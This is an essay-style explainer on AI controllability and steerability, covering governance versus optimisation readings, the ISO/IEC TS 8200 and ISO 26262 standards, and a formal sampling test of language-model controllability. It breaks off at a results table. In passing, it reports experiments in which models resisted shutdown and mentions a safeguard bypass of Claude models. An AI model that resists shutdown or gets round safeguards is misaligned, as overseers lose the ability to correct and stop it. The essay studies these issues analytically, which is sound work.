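# AI Controllability and Steerability: Governance Concepts or Optimisation Targets?

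## What the dispute is about

Controllability and steerability are terms for how far people can direct what an AI system does. Developers, standards bodies and lawmakers use them, but not always to mean the same thing. An engineer may keep rewriting a chatbot's instructions and testing it until 95% of its answers have the formal tone a client requested. An official may order a company to stop a system that is doing harm. People call both control, but the engineer needs a measurement and a way to change the result, while the official needs legal power, evidence and someone at the company who can actually shut the system down.

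Both kinds of control can appear in a single episode. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, fully by 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block that bypass. An outside authority therefore imposed the stop, and it was lifted after an engineering fix that Anthropic presumably tuned against a measured rate of blocked attempts.

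The dispute is about how engineering an AI system to be controllable relates to having authority over it. When a company or a legislator calls a system controllable, the word may refer to something that oversight depends on or to a score that developers raise like any other.

### The terms

A steering method is any technique for shifting a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Prompting does this with words in the model's input, including the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer or deployer places before every conversation. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, which changes its parameters, the numbers it learned in its original training. Activation steering leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the model's internal numerical states while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to add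 a vector multiplied by a strength α.

Steerability is how reliably someone using a steering method gets the behaviour they are aiming for. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, call a model steerable if it reliably produces outputs that match a variety of user goals. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines steerability more broadly, as how effectively engineering interventions can change a system's behaviour. It distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to reach the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to draw out behaviour that the builders disallowed. Without the qualifier "authorised", steerability in this broader sense includes attackers' success as well as that of builders and users.

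Controllability is the property of a system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning, which is roughly the sense in the technical standard ISO/IEC TS 8200. The controller may be a person, an organisation or a device. Intervening includes pausing, overriding and switching off, none of which calls for fine adjustment of what the system writes. (Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes, has a formal sense of its own, which concerns the states that inputs can bring a system to.)

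Writers use "controllability" for both a broad governance principle and a measured score. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats "human controllability" as a principle under which people keep the capacity to direct, oversee and override AI systems, and extends it to regulators and audit trails. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for methods that steer a model while it runs, controllability is a score. The testers try each method at several strengths on data set aside for calibration, then use the strength with the best overall controllability score in every later test. The benchmark counts a method as reliable only if the model also keeps its general abilities and the steering still works under stress.

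That score is an optimisation target, a measured quantity that developers train, select or adjust a system to improve. Adjusting the system for this purpose is called performance tuning. The formal chatbot's target is the share of its answers that pass as formal, which depends on a readout, the measurement a tester uses to decide what the system did. Tuning can go wrong even when judged only as optimisation. Chang and colleagues warn that a single score may hide other changes in open-ended text. For instance, answers might lose some of their content as they become more formal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that under realistic conditions training does not even produce models that fully satisfy the objective their developers specified, let alone the one they had in mind.

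Governance is the exercise of authority over AI systems and their makers, with oversight and accountability. Oversight means supervising a system and those who control it, with the means to detect failures and have them corrected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the political theorist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. A tone score might help a little with observing the conduct, but it doesn't provide a body that can demand a justification.

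### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025) make the most careful attempt to separate control from oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, and complain that academics and policymakers conflate the two. They classify activities by time (before, while or after a system acts) and by level, with technical and day-to-day human arrangements at the operational level and governance above it. They define control as operational activity before or while a system acts, and oversight as activity that belongs to management or governance, happens afterwards, or both. The distinction comes partly from research on company boards, where controlling means starting, limiting or ending an action and overseeing means watching what others do.

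A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, is therefore control. So is a system prompt that keeps a model from producing unacceptable text. This makes some steering methods controls in the full sense, and a user who gets round such a prompt has defeated a real control. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, is oversight even though it happens before release. Appeals against automated decisions and the reporting of near misses are also oversight.

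Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight which aims to prevent harm still needs control. Suppose a red team finds and reports that a model will help a stranger break into a bank account. The report does not change the model, so somebody still has to retrain it, filter its output or restrict what it can reach, and these are all controls. Similarly, anomaly detection software flags odd behaviour and alerts a person, but the alert prevents harm only if that person has a means of intervening and uses it in time.

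The argument covers less than it may seem to. A bank can find a fraudulent payment the next day and reverse it, and a court can make a company pay for harm that its system did last year. Neither requires control of the system while it runs. Oversight after the event also gives managers a reason to reduce risks in advance, and it warns other firms. Manheim and Homewood count it as oversight but think it insufficient where people could lose control of an AI system, because some harms are irreversible. They require all oversight to be able to detect failures. Control can also work with no person watching. Engineers hold a car's fuel injection within fixed limits because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise.

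Their boundary also depends on how one defines the system. A production line with a human inspector at the end can count as an automated line plus an overseer, or as one system that includes a person. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management and say that it affects how people run the line. Similarly, when someone orders an AI system stopped, the decision to give the order is governance, and cutting off access is control. Perez makes nearly the same distinction, calling a switch a technical artefact and stopping a legal and institutional practice.

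### The governance reading and the target reading

The governance reading treats controllability as a condition of oversight. Put most strongly, it holds that people cannot oversee a system they cannot change, even if they can see everything it does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the more modest claim that meaningful oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) requires that people can monitor them in real time and override them where necessary. It also argues that kill switches and rollbacks may not always work, because agents may act at superhuman speed and some of their actions are irreversible.

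Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, goes a good deal further and wants formal control theory at the centre of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier thinks this kind of analysis key to the assurances that governments and regulators will need. A toy model shows the idea. Let $w_t$ stand for a model's parameters at step $t$, and let $y_t$ be some safety measurement of its output:

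$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the controller's adjustment, $c$ describes how each parameter affects the measurement, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. The controller chooses adjustments to keep $y_t$ near a target $y^*$ set by policy, such as a toxicity score below some limit. If this worked on real systems, a regulator could set a limit and receive a calculated assurance that the system would stay close to it, and the optimisation target would then be an instrument of governance. But expecting it to work on real systems is a large assumption, since the model requires behaviour to depend linearly on the parameters and the controller to know $c$ already. Perrier offers the model as an illustration.

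Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) argue in *Normative active inference* that steering can itself be a kind of governance. They distinguish "actor governance", the rules for companies that build and sell AI, from "agent governance", in which the AI agent regulates its own conduct through control systems that its designers built in. In their simulation, a self-driving car must make way for an emergency vehicle. It can cross a solid line, which the traffic code normally forbids, or stay in its lane until the line becomes dashed, and its preferences between outcomes change with the legal context. The simulation covers only this one driving decision, and they claim only a proof of principle. Even a perfect result would not settle who writes the legal context into the car.

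On the target reading, a steering score measures only how closely a system met a target that somebody chose. It doesn't show who chose the target or who answers for the choice. The chatbot would still score 95% if a ministry, or an intruder with access to the system prompt, had picked the tone. Setting a target always involves a choice that someone should answer for. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that even an instruction as bland as "be helpful" contains a judgement about what helpfulness is and whose perspective counts.

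Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the best argument for this, although it is about alignment and the argument has to be extended to steerability. Alignment concerns whether systems optimise for the right objectives, while legitimacy concerns by what right anyone sets those objectives and whether the people who live under them accept that authority. Abiri writes that treating an aligned system as legitimate for that reason alone "mistakes performance for authorization". The evidence comes from social media, where platforms gave people far more reach and easier ways to speak, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should make the rules. This is decent evidence that performance does not secure acceptance, but it does not rule out that an accepted authority would need well-steered systems to get anything done.

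Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, similarly distinguish an inner loop of training and evaluation from an outer loop that decides who may operate a deployed agent, for how long and accountable to whom. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the point to its own proposal, a mechanism that would check every action of a system against a policy with mathematical certainty. The certainty covers only enforcement, and people must still judge whether the policy is correct. The works named here do not treat technical control as irrelevant. Chandra and colleagues want to enforce the outer loop's decisions with a technical control, a signed licence that releases computing power to the agent. Someone who took the target reading to its extreme might still call self-governance by a developer incoherent, since one party would set the target, tune towards it and mark the result.

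Read strictly, the two short forms are compatible, since one concerns what oversight requires and the other concerns what a score cannot show. The disagreement arises when a developer reports high steerability and infers that its system is under oversight. Someone who holds the governance reading can accept the report as partial evidence of oversight, because it shows that the system can be steered. Someone who holds the target reading will reply that it shows only that the developer can steer it.

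### Necessary but not sufficient

An intermediate view accepts both short forms: oversight needs controllability, and controllability alone does not amount to oversight. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, state it by way of two kinds of control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should use those capabilities. The institutional kind depends on the technical kind, they argue, and the technical kind protects little without it. (On a broader definition, which counts setting goals as well as achieving them as control, some of the institutional part already belongs to the word.)

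Perez reports an analysis in which two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that the analysis kept, no one stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring usually had some practical means of intervening but no one with clear authority to use it, while cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents usually lacked the technical capacity. The first group suggests that controllability is not enough for oversight, and the second suggests that authority is not enough either. The proportions deserve some caution because they rest on language models' judgements about what could have happened, but both kinds of gap look real.

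Those who hold the intermediate view still have to specify which kind of controllability is necessary. Stopping a system may not require steerability. Perez notes that a model's output becomes an action only through the ordinary software around it, so revoking a credential or cutting a connection will halt the action whatever the model produces. Steering methods, by contrast, can fail to stop a system. Perez reports experiments on models from 2025 in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that most of the models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where a developer would naturally put it.

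The June 2026 order is a reason to doubt that oversight needs only an off switch and can leave fine adjustment to the engineers. Anthropic could cut access, but not for foreign nationals alone, so an order about some of its users led it to withdraw both models from all of them.

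## A technical standard for controllability: ISO/IEC TS 8200

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, is a 34-page specification from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It serves mainly as guidance for designing and using AI systems, and is based roughly on the idea that an off switch is useful only if somebody can tell that the system needs stopping and the system then stops. It applies to companies, government agencies and charities, and to every stage in a system's life.

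A system can be controllable in this sense if it can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and can accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations. If a dashboard shows staff that the system has double-booked a theatre but they cannot override the booking, the system meets only the first condition. A system with a stop button but no dashboard would meet only the second, because staff would not know when to press the button.

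### What counts as a state

A state in TS 8200 is a stage or phase of operation, such as a vehicle running at low speed or a model in training. Designers divide the continuous numbers inside a system into a limited list of such stages. ISO/IEC recommend that each state should mean something for the system's purpose and last long enough for testers to examine it. Qualified people should be able to observe it, through logs or debugging tools for instance, and there should be defined operations for entering it. (Asking for defined ways into a state comes close to what control theory means by controllability.)

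Designers can also classify states as safe or unsafe. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, whether or not the system works as specified. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI system that evaluates credit applications and blocks a loan because it predicted the repayment risk wrongly. On their account, this failure does not mean that the system has entered an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree, and measurement cannot settle the question, because whether a wrongful refusal is an "unwanted consequence" depends on who decides which consequences are unwanted.

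ISO/IEC TS 8200 acknowledges that designers cannot list every state of a deep learning system, because nobody can work out all of a model's possible outputs in advance. This is a serious limit for a chatbot, which can write practically any text. It is less serious for stopping a system, which depends on coarser states. An operator can tell whether a model is running, paused or disconnected from the internet without predicting its output. The condition about state is therefore realistic for stopping or restricting a language model, but much harder to meet for controlling what it writes.

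### Control points and handovers

Instructions enter a system at control points, the parts of its interface where someone can apply a control. A control point can be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. ISO/IEC TS 8200 also allows a controller to use a system's ordinary functions for control, so a control point need not be purpose-built. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. In these terms, Anthropic in June 2026 had control points for cutting off access to its two models, but no span of control for cutting off only foreign nationals.

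ISO/IEC TS 8200 counts control as effective only if it works as intended, goes through the correct span and has acceptable side effects. Anthropic's withdrawal did cut off the foreign nationals, but people would probably disagree about whether everyone else's loss of access was an acceptable side effect.

In a transfer of control, the outgoing controller releases a set of control points and the incoming controller takes them over. TS 8200 calls the first step disengagement and the second engagement. The transfer hands over the means of control without using them, so it does not itself correct anything. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) gives one everyday example from OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. The user hovers over the agent's virtual browser to take control.

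Handovers can fail in ways that a test of either controller alone would miss. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount et al., 2018), a study for the US road safety agency, analysed a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. One hazard it identified is that neither the driver nor the car may be steering for a moment if the system switches itself off while the driver is looking elsewhere. It cites a study in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert. In other studies, drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. TS 8200 also warns of uncertainty on both the system's and the controller's side of a transfer.

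ISO/IEC also define the cost of control as the resources it uses, such as time, energy and material, together with its effects outside the system. They treat the cost of transferring control separately and ideally want transfers to stay within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity. Some effects of control are permanent, such as the partial cut left in a part when a controller stops a machine midway.

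TS 8200 uses the term "out-of-control state" for when a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The cause may be a broken connection, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem. ISO/IEC class this state as unsafe, and the definition makes no exception for a system that is doing its job well.

### A worked example: the infusion pump

Time matters as much as the two conditions do, as an invented example can show. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein, and an AI system adjusts the rate. A fault makes the pump deliver too much, and the excess can do harm 60 seconds later. The pump takes 20 seconds to detect the fault, a nurse needs 25 seconds to take over, and correcting the flow takes another 10:

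$$20 + 25 + 10 = 55 < 60$$

Control succeeds with five seconds in hand. Now suppose the alarm sounds 10 seconds late, perhaps because the software waits to rule out a false reading:

$$20 + 10 + 25 + 10 = 65 > 60$$

The nurse now finishes correcting the flow five seconds after harm becomes possible. The pump meets both of TS 8200's conditions in each version, since it shows its state and responds to commands, but in one version it shows its state too late. To make up for the late alarm, the hospital would have to get the handover below 20 seconds or save time elsewhere.

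ISO/IEC hold that people can test whether control is effective, and such testing has to take the design of the transfer into account. TS 8200's clause on verification and validation covers functional tests, non-functional tests and retrospective validation, and the document's annexes contain example reports. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it does its job for the people who use it. A tester might verify on a bench that the pump's handover takes 25 seconds, but the same pump could easily fail validation on a night ward where one nurse is looking after twelve patients.

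A manufacturer can also tune handover time, though the share of handovers that meet the deadline would be a better target than the average time. With the prompt alarm, control succeeds whenever the handover takes less than 30 seconds. If four nurses in five take about 21 seconds and the fifth takes 40, the average is about 25 seconds, but the fifth nurse's patient is in danger. Tuning controllability this way seems sensible, as long as the measurement tracks the harm.

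### Whose control?

The quickest fix for the pump may be to replace the nurse as controller with a separate program that watches the flow and can switch the pump to a fixed safe rate. This would save the 25 seconds of handover and make the pump easier to control, but it would also reduce people's role in controlling it. TS 8200 allows this because its controller can be an authorised human "or another external agent". ISO/IEC regard a controllable AI system as two systems together, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. They count the second as the external agent, apparently even if the pump's own manufacturer wrote it.

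That complicates the support that TS 8200 seems to give the governance reading. ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", on the grounds that a human-machine interface would not be technically feasible without it. This seems right for oversight that aims to prevent harm, but it is probably too strong as a claim about all oversight, since some oversight works after the event.

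But a system can meet a prerequisite for oversight even if nobody oversees it. ISO/IEC TS 8200 states in its introduction that it "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". Its definitions refer to authority only through the word "authorized" before "human", and none of them specifies who authorises that human.

TS 8200 also distinguishes its meaning of control from those of other standards in the same family. In ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, control means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. In ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems, user controllability is part of usability and concerns the interface, whereas TS 8200 is more about the functions that allow for control.

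ISO/IEC TR 24368, a report on ethical and societal concerns, is closer to what an official enforcing a legal duty of human oversight would want. According to *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), human control in the report means that important decisions stay subject to human review. This involves having a qualified person in the loop, who might authorise automated decisions, and judging critically how and when to delegate decisions to AI. A system could report its state and follow every instruction without anyone having reviewed its decisions or judged whether to delegate them.

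TS 8200 also gives some support to the reading of controllability as an optimisation target. It adopts the engineering sense of control, which is to monitor a system's output, compare it with the expected output and correct the system when they differ. This definition applies no matter who supplies the expected output. TS 8200 also mentions that an external agent can implement its control logic using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, so the controller itself may be tuned towards a score.

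The out-of-control state is harder to fit into a reading of controllability as an optimisation target. If an intruder locks out the operators of the chatbot that gives formal answers 95% of the time, so that they can neither change its instructions nor shut it down, its score stays at 95%. But the chatbot is out of control under the TS 8200 definition, and raising the score would not change that.

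So TS 8200 fits best with the intermediate view, since it deals with what Rosenbacke and colleagues call technical control and leaves open who has the authority and time to use it. That is reasonable, because an engineering committee could hardly choose the staff who oversee a system in, say, a hospital. But it would be misleading for a company to present conformity with TS 8200 as proof that somebody oversees its system.

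### Controllability classes in car safety

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses a controllability rating to help determine how strict the requirements on a manufacturer are. Becker and colleagues quote its definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with support from external measures. Those people can include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver. Controllability in ISO 26262 therefore describes what people can do about a failure, whereas in TS 8200 it is a property of the system.

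Engineers rate each hazardous event in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the safety requirements are. The levels go from A up to D, the strictest, and below A comes QM, where ordinary quality management is enough. With severity at S3 and exposure held fixed at E2 or above, each step from C1 to C3 raises the required level by one:

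| Class | Description | Drivers usually able to avoid harm | Level at S3, E4 | Level at S3, E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B | QM |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C | A |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D | B |

C0, "controllable in general", does not appear in the lookup table. The levels come from the 2011 edition, as reproduced by Becker and colleagues. In Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the software engineers Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee quote the 90% threshold for C2 from an annex to that edition. The 99% threshold for C1 follows from the rule that neighbouring classes differ by an order of magnitude. If up to 10% of drivers may fail to avoid harm at C2, up to 1% may fail at C1.

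These percentages are less firm than they look. Hobbs and Lee point out that the annex is informative and doesn't specify which drivers to count or how often "usually" is. A manufacturer must decide both. Because a C1 rating brings lighter requirements than C3, the manufacturer has an obvious incentive to decide in ways that favour C1, and the class itself could then become an optimisation target.

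Controllability is still different from a performance score. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the hazards of malfunctioning electronics and excludes their nominal performance. A company could make its lane-keeping system twice as accurate in normal use without changing what a driver can do when it fails.

The rating can depend heavily on whether the driver is paying attention. Becker and colleagues considered cars that steer and control their speed while the driver is meant to keep watching. They rated the hazard of the car steering too little and leaving its lane at level B with an attentive driver and level D with an inattentive one. They rated the hazard of it steering too much at level D in both cases, presumably because even an attentive driver may not correct a sudden swerve in time.

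The ISO controllability classes are not much use when a car has no driver. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance for highly automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, and gave them all the most cautious rating, C3, which means "difficult to control or uncontrollable". Under TS 8200, however, the same car could be highly controllable if it had an excellent backup system, because the backup counts as a controller.

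Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck, propose a way round this in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. They note that the 2018 edition keeps the classes C0 to C3 and still assumes an attentive driver. They would add a rating for "transferability", the car's ability to hand control to its own fallback and reach a safe condition before a deadline. Much as in the pump example, testers would record when the car detected the fault, started the fallback and reached a safe condition. They would also record where the car stopped, since stopping in a live lane may create a new hazard.

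The proposed classes run from T0, the best, to T3. They rest on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a lucky run of a few tests would not earn a good class. Shinde and colleagues also compare what a design promises with what tests support under stated conditions:

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{achievable}} - T_{\text{designed}}$$

If the design specifies T0 but the evidence for roads with blocked shoulders supports only T2, the gap is 2, and the claim is invalid for those roads unless the company changes the design or keeps the car off them. This is still a proposal, and the thresholds for each class have yet to be calibrated. But it ties a controllability claim to particular conditions and to evidence that outsiders can contest, which would make the claim far more useful to an overseer than a single average.

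### Revisions and use

TS 8200 has not changed since 2024, and ISO/IEC still listed the first edition as the published one in July 2026. ISO 26262, however, is under revision. *Road vehicles*, the project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work on Part 3, which contains the controllability classes, to October 2024 and gives the part a new title, "Product development at the item level". Two other parts are further along. The drafts of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, on hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, both carry a ballot date of 14 October 2026. A new edition could allow for a controller that is not a person, as Hobbs and Lee suggested years ago, but the new title and ballot dates don't show whether it will.

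There is little evidence that anyone uses TS 8200. SIS (2024) in Sweden, BSI (2024) in Britain and CSA in Canada have each adopted it under the same title, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) gives it one sentence in a long list. This shows that the document is available, but published accounts of a company testing an AI system against it are hard to find. TS 8200 might have suited Shinde and colleagues, who set out to measure how well a machine hands over control, but it is not one of the six safety standards among which they place their framework.

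## A formal test of whether language models are controllable

TS 8200 makes controllability depend on two conditions: a system must represent its state to a controller, and it must execute the controller's instructions. Control theory has mathematical versions of both. They date to 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, which intrinsic properties of a machine matter for controlling it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models and image generators. A model that does what users ask nearly every time can still fail its test for controllability, and a model whose output has almost nothing to do with the request can pass.

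### Kalman's rank test

Kalman described a machine by its state, the smallest collection of numbers that anyone needs in order to predict what it will do next. Inputs change the state, and outputs are whatever an engineer can measure. In the simplest models the state changes in steps, by a linear rule:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the input. The matrix $A$ determines how the state carries over from one step to the next, and $B$ determines which parts of the state the input directly affects. Kalman called a system completely controllable if, from any starting state, some series of inputs brings it to zero in a finite time. Reachability means that some series of inputs can take the system from zero to any state. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the two properties are equivalent if $A$ has an inverse, as it does in both examples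 below.

Suppose the state is two numbers, and the input acts only on the first:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With $A_1$, the first number might be the speed of a trolley on a frictionless track, and the second the position of another, untouched trolley. Pushing the first trolley never moves the second. With $A_2$, the second number is the position of the first trolley, which changes by half its speed at every half-second step. The push still acts directly only on the speed, but the speed then changes the position.

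The rank test detects this difference without any pushing. In the form that Caltech's *State Feedback* gives, an engineer writes $B$ and $AB$ side by side and checks whether the columns point in independent directions:

$$[B \;\; A_1B] = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad [B \;\; A_2B] = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has rank 1, meaning its columns cover only one direction, so the input can never affect the second number. The second matrix has rank 2, so its system is controllable. The input can move the trolley one metre and leave it at rest by adding 2 metres per second to its speed and subtracting the same amount half a second later.

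Observability is the matching property for measurement. A system is observable if someone who records its outputs can work out its state. If a sensor reports the trolley's position, two readings also give its speed. If the sensor reports only the speed, nobody can tell where the trolley is, although they could still push it to any position. Gilbert (1963) notes that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that no measurement of the available outputs will reveal. Observability is therefore close to TS 8200's condition about representing state, and formal controllability to its condition about executing instructions.

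An engineer's verdict on whether a system is controllable can depend on what they measure. Kalman gives the example of two identical subsystems that share one input and whose outputs are added together. The input can steer the sum but not a certain other combination of the two, so an engineer who looked only at the sum would wrongly conclude that the whole system was under control. The same mistake is possible with $A_1$, because changing the first number can set the total to any value while the second number stays the same.

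Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, shows that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Someone testing the system from outside can learn nothing about the rest and, for some systems whose rules change over time, cannot even establish whether the system is stable. The theorem covers linear systems, so it applies to language models only by analogy. But an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies seems to be in much the same position.

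### A conversation as a control system

The rank test applies to linear systems, but a language model's behaviour is nonlinear, and it has no small matrix $A$ to inspect. *Kalman's controllability rank condition* (Sontag, 1991) surveys generalisations to nonlinear systems, but these test accessibility, a weaker property (roughly, that the inputs can reach a full-dimensional region, though perhaps not every point). They also require the system's equations, which someone testing a chatbot from outside does not have.

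Cheng and colleagues therefore estimate by sampling. They treat a conversation as a control system that advances one turn at a time. The state is the opening text at first, and after that the model's latest output. The input is the user's next message, though it could also be another steering method, such as activation steering. The model uses the conversation so far to produce the next state, and a readout converts that state into a value, such as the length of a sentence or a formality score between 0 and 1.

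Cheng and colleagues define three properties, which they say developers of steering methods usually take for granted. An output is reachable from a given opening if some series of inputs produces it. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every opening. It is calibrated if its output matches the request, so that asking for a formality of 0.3 gives about 0.3. The researchers study whether suitable inputs exist, not how best to choose them or whether an ordinary user would find them.

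The testers relax the properties in two ways to make them measurable. First, they divide the scale into bins and accept any value in the target bin, because a language model can write only a countable number of texts and may never produce one with a formality of exactly 0.333. Second, they allow some openings to fail. A bin belongs to the α-controllable set if the model can reach it from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings. Their example uses four openings and measures sentence length. If the model can reach lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words from three openings each, those four lengths are the controllable set at α = 0.25, even though the three openings differ from length to length.

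### How many samples the test needs

The testers draw $k$ openings at random and, from each, run $m$ conversations with random requests. The outputs from one opening give an estimate of its reachable set. The outputs that appear in all $k$ of these sets give the estimate of the controllable set. Cheng and colleagues prove how large the two numbers must be:

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right), \qquad k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

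$N$ is the number of bins, and $p$ is the smallest share of samples that makes a bin count as reachable. $\delta_R$ is the accepted chance of missing such a bin from one opening. $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimated controllable set may wrongly include, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit.

The first bound follows from the chance of missing a bin. If a bin has probability at least $p$, one sample misses it with probability at most $1-p$, and $m$ independent samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$, and requiring this to be no more than $\delta_R$ gives the formula. The second bound is similar. A bin reachable from too few openings remains after $k$ random openings with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$, so enough openings will probably eliminate it.

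Take 10 bins with $p = 0.05$, $\delta_R = 0.0005$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$:

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.00005}{\log 0.95} \approx 193.1, \qquad k \ge \frac{\log 0.0025}{\log 0.9} \approx 56.9$$

The testers need 194 samples from each of 57 openings, or 11,058 conversations. The overall confidence is

$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.9995^{57} \approx 0.92$$

Cheng and colleagues aim for 95% in their own experiments, which takes only a little more sampling. With $\delta_C$ set to 0.025 and $\delta_R$ to 0.0004, for instance, they need 198 samples from each of 64 openings.

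These bounds require neither knowledge of the model nor the assumption that it is linear, which is an advance on Perrier's toy model, which required both. They also seem reasonably tight. In a check with the small model Gemma3-4B, the first bound required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough.

The test needs far more samples to cover rare behaviour. At $p = 0.05$ it gives no guarantee about outputs that appear in fewer than one sample in twenty, which is acceptable for tone but not for instructions on making a weapon. Lowering $p$ to 0.001 in the worked case requires 9,899 samples per opening and over 560,000 in total.

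Positive verdicts are also more reliable than negative ones. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate always includes everything in the α-controllable set, but this seems to be wrong whenever α is above zero. In their example with four openings, each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 is unreachable from one opening, so the outputs common to all four would include none of them. With 57 openings, an output reachable from 95% of all possible openings has only about a 5% chance of being reachable from all 57. A negative verdict may therefore mean only that the model could not reach some outputs from a few openings.

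### What the models could reach

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) for short texts with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 100%. Another language model wrote the openings, which were unrelated to formality, and a neural network scored the results. After each miss, the model received a scripted message with the text's score, the requested score and whether the text was too formal or too informal. This continued for up to five turns. The first request contained five worked examples in one version, such as "hey man how's it goin" for 0%, and none in the other.

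Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole range within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Telling a model its score did not reliably bring it closer to the target. In one conversation the request was for 96.31% and Qwen3-4B overshot with 99.72%. It then told the reader four times to "kindly proceed to the designated location", in three slightly different wordings, with scores that stayed above 99.6%, and its final answer repeated its second. (The test counts this as a success, because it tolerates an error of 0.1.)

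Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, without examples, and found that the larger the model, the more of the formality range it could reach. (The comparison used five turns according to the paper's text, but one according to a caption.) Calibration improved much less at the larger sizes. The 14B model still had an average error of about 0.25, compared with one third for random output. A model that always wrote text of exactly 50% formality would also have an average error of 0.25, so the comparison with random output may make the 14B model look better calibrated than it is. Today's leading models are probably far larger, so these results may not apply to them.

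The order of the models also changes with the task. The table gives the share of the requested range in the estimated controllable set, with five examples and five turns:

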